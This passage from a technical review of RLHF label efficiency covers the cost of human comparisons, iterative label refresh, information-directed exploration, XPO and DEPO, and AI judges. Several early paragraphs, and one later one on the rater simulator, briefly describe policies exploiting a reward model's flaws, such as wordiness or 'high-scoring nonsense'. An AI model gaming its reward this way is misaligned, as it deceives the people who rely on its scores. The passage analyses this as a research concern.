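All of these experiments except Noukhovitch and colleagues' RLHF runs used automatic checks on mathematics, puzzles or code. The importance ratio depends only on the two policies, so it grows the same way when a reward model scores the responses, and the effective sample size should still be usable to detect when a few responses dominate an update. Noukhovitch and colleagues' results also suggest that a lag of one update is safe for short summaries, and that online DPO tolerates a longer lag.

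The effective sample size doesn't measure whether the reward model's scores are right. If the reward model overrates wordy answers, a policy can exploit this even when every response comes from the current policy and the effective sample size equals the batch size. Song and colleagues' test for collapse may also fail, because it relies on a sudden drop in reward, which wouldn't occur if the policy had learned to produce high-scoring nonsense.

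The lack of a fixed reference policy is a more serious concern. Huang and colleagues left out the KL penalty because they found it limited learning. OAPL penalises distance only from the latest generator, so over many rounds the policy can move arbitrarily far from the original model, as it can in DPO with a refreshed reference policy. This may be harmless with an accurate answer checker, but a learned reward becomes less reliable as the policy moves further away.

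OAPL's estimate $\hat V$ could also cause trouble because it weights high scores exponentially. With $\beta=1$, a response that the reward model overrates by 3 points gets about 20 times the weight it should, which lowers the targets for the other responses in its group. A larger $\beta$ would reduce this effect. Ritter and colleagues didn't test OAPL with a reward model or with a penalty for leaving the original policy, and VCPO and the collapse laws also haven't been tested on human preferences.

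## How many human labels each approach needs

A method can save computation while wasting human labels, or the reverse. DPO on a fixed dataset needs little computation, but some of its labels may compare responses that the trained policy would never write. PPO with a frozen reward model generates new responses at every update but uses no new labels. In a 2026 simulation at Google DeepMind, collecting labels during training and choosing the most informative comparisons gave the same quality as collecting all the labels at the start, with less than a tenth as many.

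### What a comparison costs

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates that it costs $0.67 to have a person compare two summaries of a Reddit post. This is based on an average of 304 words and Google Cloud's price at the time, about $0.11 per 50 words. It excludes the cost of training annotators or hiring experts. At the same rate, comparing two 1,000-word answers would cost $4.40, so longer responses raise the cost of labeling as well as generation.

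The price of a human label varies a lot between tasks. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers $18 an hour and collected 2,000 rankings of response pairs and 4,000 ratings of single responses for $1,000, or about 17 cents per judgement. For images, *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) assumes $0.05 per comparison, or $47,950 for a dataset of 959,000 comparisons.

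At $0.67 each, 200,000 comparisons cost $134,000. Cheng and colleagues' successful reinforcement-learning runs took 1,697 GPU-hours. If a GPU-hour costs $2, that is about $3,400, the price of roughly 5,000 comparisons. For a small model, a team that relies on human raters may therefore save more by using labels efficiently than by avoiding sampling.

### New labels every week

The best-known early example of regularly refreshed labels comes from Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers chatted with a 52-billion-parameter model and, at each turn, picked the more helpful of two responses.

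Anthropic first collected 44,000 such comparisons with its starting model. It then collected 52,000 with a version that generated several responses, usually 16, and used a preference model to select among them. Finally, it collected 22,000 over about five weeks with RLHF-trained models that it replaced roughly once a week. Each time, it added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained a new preference model and then trained a new policy against it.

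The labels were refreshed because the preference model became less reliable at high scores, where it had few examples. A better policy writes more responses of that quality, so comparisons between them supply the missing examples. These comparisons are also harder to judge. The final preference model predicted the workers' choices 74% of the time for the starting model's responses but only 67% for the RLHF models' responses.

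To check that the improvement didn't come only from more data, Bai and colleagues trained two policies with the same settings and the same number of comparisons. One used 44,000 comparisons from the starting model, and the other used about 15,000 from each of the three stages. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. Labels on better responses were therefore more useful, but the gain can't be attributed entirely to the weekly updates, because a third of the mixture came from the intermediate stage. Bai and colleagues also suspect that the quality of their crowdworkers improved during the project.

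Refreshing the policy can make the data less varied, because RLHF narrows the range of a model's responses. Anthropic partly countered this by deploying several versions of the model at once. Meta followed a similar weekly schedule for Llama 2, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, and kept 1.5 million existing open-source comparisons in the training data throughout.

### Four ways to collect labels

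In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) measured how much the timing and choice of comparisons affect the number of labels needed. They started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had undergone supervised fine-tuning, and had 200,000 varied training prompts. They simulated human raters with a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. To label each pair of responses, they converted the reward model's scores into a Bradley-Terry probability and used it to sample a choice.

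They compared four schemes, each with one comparison per prompt:

| Scheme | Responses that the rater compares | When the reward model and policy change |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | two from the initial policy | after all the labels are in |
| Periodic | two from the latest policy | after every 25,600 labels, starting again from the initial weights |
| Online | a random two of 16 from the current policy | after every 64 labels |
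| Information-directed | the most informative two of 16 from the current policy | after every 64 labels |

"Offline" here means only that the rater judges responses from the initial policy. The policy still trains on its own new responses, as in PPO with a frozen reward model, so the experiment does not directly test DPO on fixed pairs.

Asghari and colleagues tried updating the policy online without a reward model. Their best version did somewhat better than the offline scheme but wasn't competitive with online training that used a reward model. This fits the earlier evidence that separate reward models help.

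### The online loop

In the online scheme, each cycle goes like this:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. The rater compares two of the 16 for each prompt.
3. The reward model trains on these 64 choices.
4. The policy trains on the compared pair, and on a pair made of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses.
5. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 new prompts. The reward model scores them, and the policy trains on two more pairs per prompt without any help from the rater.

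The online scheme uses 32 responses per label, compared with four in the offline scheme (two for the rater and two for training the policy). If the online scheme reaches the same quality with a tenth of the labels, it still needs fewer responses overall, about 640,000 for 20,000 labels compared with about 800,000 for 200,000 offline labels. The periodic scheme wastes computation because it retrains everything from the beginning each round. Over eight rounds, it takes about 4.5 times as many policy updates as offline training.

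Each policy update compares a response $y$ with another response $y'$. Leaving out the penalty for moving too far, the policy moves in the direction

$$\Big(p(y\succ y'\mid x)-\tfrac12+\epsilon\Big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

where $p$ is the reward model's estimate of the probability that $y$ wins. The policy trains on the pair in both orders. If $p$ is 0.8 and $\epsilon$ is zero, the multipliers are 0.3 for the better response and −0.3 for the worse one. With $\epsilon=0.05$, they become 0.35 and −0.25.

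Asghari and colleagues call $\epsilon$ an "affirmative nudge". Without it, online training improved the policy for a while and then collapsed. Lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse, and stopping early avoided it, but both gave worse policies than the nudge did. Asghari and colleagues don't explain in detail why the nudge works. A plausible reason is that the two multipliers cancel without it, so nothing favours the sampled responses over text that the policy hasn't generated. The nudge makes the sampled responses slightly more likely on balance, much as adding a supervised loss to DPO counteracts likelihood displacement.

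The penalty that the formula omits keeps the policy close to a running average of its own recent weights, not to the original model.

### Choosing which pair to ask about

The information-directed scheme needs an estimate of how uncertain the reward model's predictions are. Asghari and colleagues added 100 small scoring networks on top of the shared language model, which increased its size by less than 5%. Each one combines a fixed network with random weights and a second network trained on the rater's choices. Training makes their predictions agree where there is enough data, but elsewhere the predictions still differ because the fixed networks do.

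Sixteen responses make 120 pairs. For each pair, the 100 scoring networks predict the probability that one response wins, and the scheme sends the rater the pair whose predictions have the highest variance. Suppose half of the networks give response A a 90% chance of beating B and the other half give it 10%. The average is 50% and the variance is 0.16, so a label would show which half is closer to the truth. If every network predicts that raters will split 50-50 on another pair, the variance is zero and one more label would add little.

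In one example, the prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

### Ten times fewer labels, and the projected thousand

Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate of offline training with 200,000. At $0.67 per label, that would save about $120,000. According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier work on choosing comparisons achieved gains of two to five times, with a narrower range of prompts.

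The tenfold gain comes from several changes combined. The offline policy trains on two random responses per prompt, whereas the online policy also trains on the best and worst of 16 and adds the nudge. Some of the gain may therefore come from better use of the reward model rather than from better labels. An offline run with these changes would separate the two effects.

The paper also projects that one million labels with the new method would match one billion with offline training. This 1,000-fold gain is an extrapolation. The experiments stopped at 200,000 labels, so the projection extends the offline curve 5,000-fold. Both curves have the form

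$$w(n)=1-\tfrac12\Big(\frac{n}{a}\Big)^{-b}$$

where $w$ is the win rate, $n$ is the number of labels, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the results. Under this formula, halving the share of comparisons that the policy loses takes $2^{1/b}$ times as many labels. That is about 1,000 times as many if $b$ is 0.10 but only about 320 if $b$ is 0.12, so a small error in the fit can change the projected gain several-fold. The formula also assumes that both methods eventually win every comparison, though a 9-billion-parameter model may well level off before that. The measured tenfold gain is much better evidence than the projection.

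### Good responses that never appear

Information-directed exploration still chooses among responses that the policy has written. If the policy almost never writes a good response, the rater will rarely see one.

Suppose the reference policy gives an unusually good answer about the wine stain once in 100,000 tries, and its reward is 1 higher than any other answer's. With $\beta=0.05$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of that answer by $e^{20}$, about 485 million, and would give it more than 99.9% of the time. But labels can't favour the answer until it is generated, and online DPO has only an 18% chance of generating it in the first 10,000 comparisons if the policy's probability of giving it doesn't change during that time.

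Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that this can make online DPO extremely inefficient. For any $\beta$ below about 0.087, they construct a problem with just two possible responses in which online DPO can, with constant probability, remain at least 1/8 below the optimum on the RLHF objective for

$$T=\tfrac12\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{8\beta}\Big)$$

comparisons. This is only about six when $\beta$ is 0.05 but 134,000 when it is 0.01. The result concerns a worst case, and weaker penalties make it worse because they allow an optimum further from what the reference policy writes.

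### Rewarding the policy for exploring

Exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), the method that Xie and colleagues propose, adds one term to online DPO. In each round, the rater compares a response from the current policy with a response $\tilde y$ from the reference policy. The next policy minimises

$$\sum_i -\log\sigma\big(\beta h_\theta^{(i)}\big)\;+\;\alpha\sum_i\log\pi_\theta(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)$$

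where $h_\theta^{(i)}$ is the usual DPO log-ratio for the $i$-th comparison and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the bonus. The added term makes the reference policy's typical responses less likely, so probability moves to responses that the rater has rarely or never seen.

In offline DPO, the same movement is a fault because nobody judges the responses that gain probability. With XPO, the rater judges them in the next round. This can identify useful new responses, and the new labels make any bad ones less likely again.

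XPO's guarantee depends on how well the best possible dataset could cover the policies that the network can represent, rather than on how well the reference policy covers them. For a single prompt, this constant is

$$C_{\text{cov}}=\min_{\mu}\max_{\pi,\,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}$$

With only two responses, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is at most 2, because $\mu$ can give each response probability $1/2$. Ignoring logarithms and factors for the range of the rewards and log-ratios, the gap from the optimum after $T$ comparisons shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{C_{\text{cov}}/T}$. It has no term that grows exponentially with $1/\beta$.

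For a real language model, $C_{\text{cov}}$ may still be enormous. If the network could represent any distribution, $C_{\text{cov}}$ would equal the number of possible responses. The guarantee also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the network can represent the optimal policy, and that the loss is minimised exactly, which is hard to do. Its error bound grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

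Xie and colleagues tested XPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in three rounds, using the training pipeline from *RLHF Workflow* (2024) and a preference model as the rater. XPO scored 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2% on Arena-Hard, compared with 27.3% and 24.9% for iterative DPO. But they warn that repeating a run with a different random seed can change such scores by three or four points. They also report results comparable to those of a model trained on four times as much data, measured in generated responses rather than human labels.

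### A bonus that depends on past comparisons

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make the bonus larger where past comparisons are less informative. Their method, DEPO, represents each response by 512 numbers taken from the model's internal state. If $\psi$ is the difference between the two responses' representations, the uncertainty about a pair is proportional to

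$$\sqrt{\psi^\top V^{-1}\psi},\qquad V=\lambda I+\sum_s\psi_s\psi_s^\top$$

where the sum runs over past comparisons. Suppose that responses differ only in length and tone, and that all 99 past comparisons were between responses of different lengths but the same tone. If each difference has size 1 and $\lambda=1$, the uncertainty is 0.1 for another pair that differs in length and 1 for a pair that differs in tone. DEPO therefore gives the second pair more encouragement.

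The table gives results after three rounds, along with those for POPO, another method with an exploration bonus. The coding tests used a different model, and their labels came from running the programs.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Win rate on held-out prompts | Coding, easy | Coding, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO in rounds | 36.1 | 72.5 | 57.6 | 14.5 |
| XPO | 38.2 | 72.9 | 58.4 | 15.2 |
| POPO | 40.1 | 73.2 | 58.2 | 15.0 |
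| DEPO | 41.6 | 74.1 | 62.5 | 18.8 |

DEPO did best in all four columns, but its lead on held-out prompts was small. These are gains after the same number of rounds, so we can't tell from them how many labels DEPO would save at equal quality.

The paper also proves a bound that is meant to improve when the comparisons cover many different directions. If $d$ is the number of features and $\gamma$ measures this variety, the exploration part of the bound grows as $\sqrt{dT/\gamma}$ instead of $d\sqrt T$. However, the proof assumes that $\psi$ has length at most 1, so $\gamma$ can't exceed $1/d$. This means $\sqrt{dT/\gamma}$ is never smaller than $d\sqrt T$, and the support for DEPO has to come from its experiments.

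It is also unclear which policies should generate the responses to compare. Xie and colleagues argue that drawing both responses from the current policy can prevent exploration when the penalty is weak. But in DEPO's tests, sampling both from the current policy worked better than pairing a response from the previous policy with one from the reference policy.

### Real raters are slower and less consistent

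All the recent experiments on choosing comparisons or adding bonuses used automatic labels. Asghari and colleagues also used the simulator that produced their labels to evaluate the final policies, so a policy that exploited its quirks would have scored well. They chose a simulator much larger than the policy to make the simulated preferences complex, but those preferences still follow the Bradley-Terry formula and never change. Human raters are less consistent. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

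The labels may also differ in price. In another of Asghari and colleagues' examples, the question was why the US government had restricted gold ownership in 1933. The least informative pair was two nearly identical sentences, and the most informative was two longer explanations with different reasoning. A person needs more time to compare the longer explanations, so using a tenth as many labels could reduce the cost by less than tenfold.

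The online loop also has to wait for people. Each cycle needs 64 choices, so using 20,000 labels takes about 313 cycles. If 64 raters worked at the same time and each cycle took five minutes, training would take 26 hours. At Anthropic's 2022 pace of 4,400 comparisons a week, collecting 20,000 labels would take four and a half weeks, and weekly updates would allow about five refreshes instead of 313.

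Asghari and colleagues didn't test such delays. Their periodic scheme first refreshes after 25,600 labels, so at 20,000 it is still the same as offline training. Bai and colleagues' controlled experiment shows that slower refreshes can improve a policy, but we don't know how much of the tenfold gain would remain with them.

### When an AI judge replaces the rater

*A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) cites the cost and slowness of human feedback as reasons researchers have turned to AI judges. An AI judge can answer within the training loop, which removes most of the delay, and it is also cheaper. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* estimates $0.06 per comparison with GPT-4 at 2023 prices, so 200,000 AI labels would cost $12,000, slightly less than 20,000 human labels would. If the judge is as good as a person, a developer can save about as much by replacing human raters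 as by choosing comparisons more carefully.

The judge isn't always that accurate. In *HRLAIF* (2024), GPT-3.5's labels were right only 55.55% of the time on mathematics, and a multi-stage procedure raised this to 80.0%. Current models are far better at mathematics, so these figures are out of date. But questions of taste or values have no answer key, so only people can tell whether the judge's choices match their own.

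*Labels or Preferences?* (2026) treats the mixture as a budgeting problem in which human comparisons cost more than AI labels but less than exact answers. AI judges reduce the number of human labels per training run, but someone still has to train or check the judge, and do it again when the policy starts producing responses unlike those the judge was trained or checked on. Asghari and colleagues' count of 20,000 labels leaves out the real human feedback used to train their simulator.
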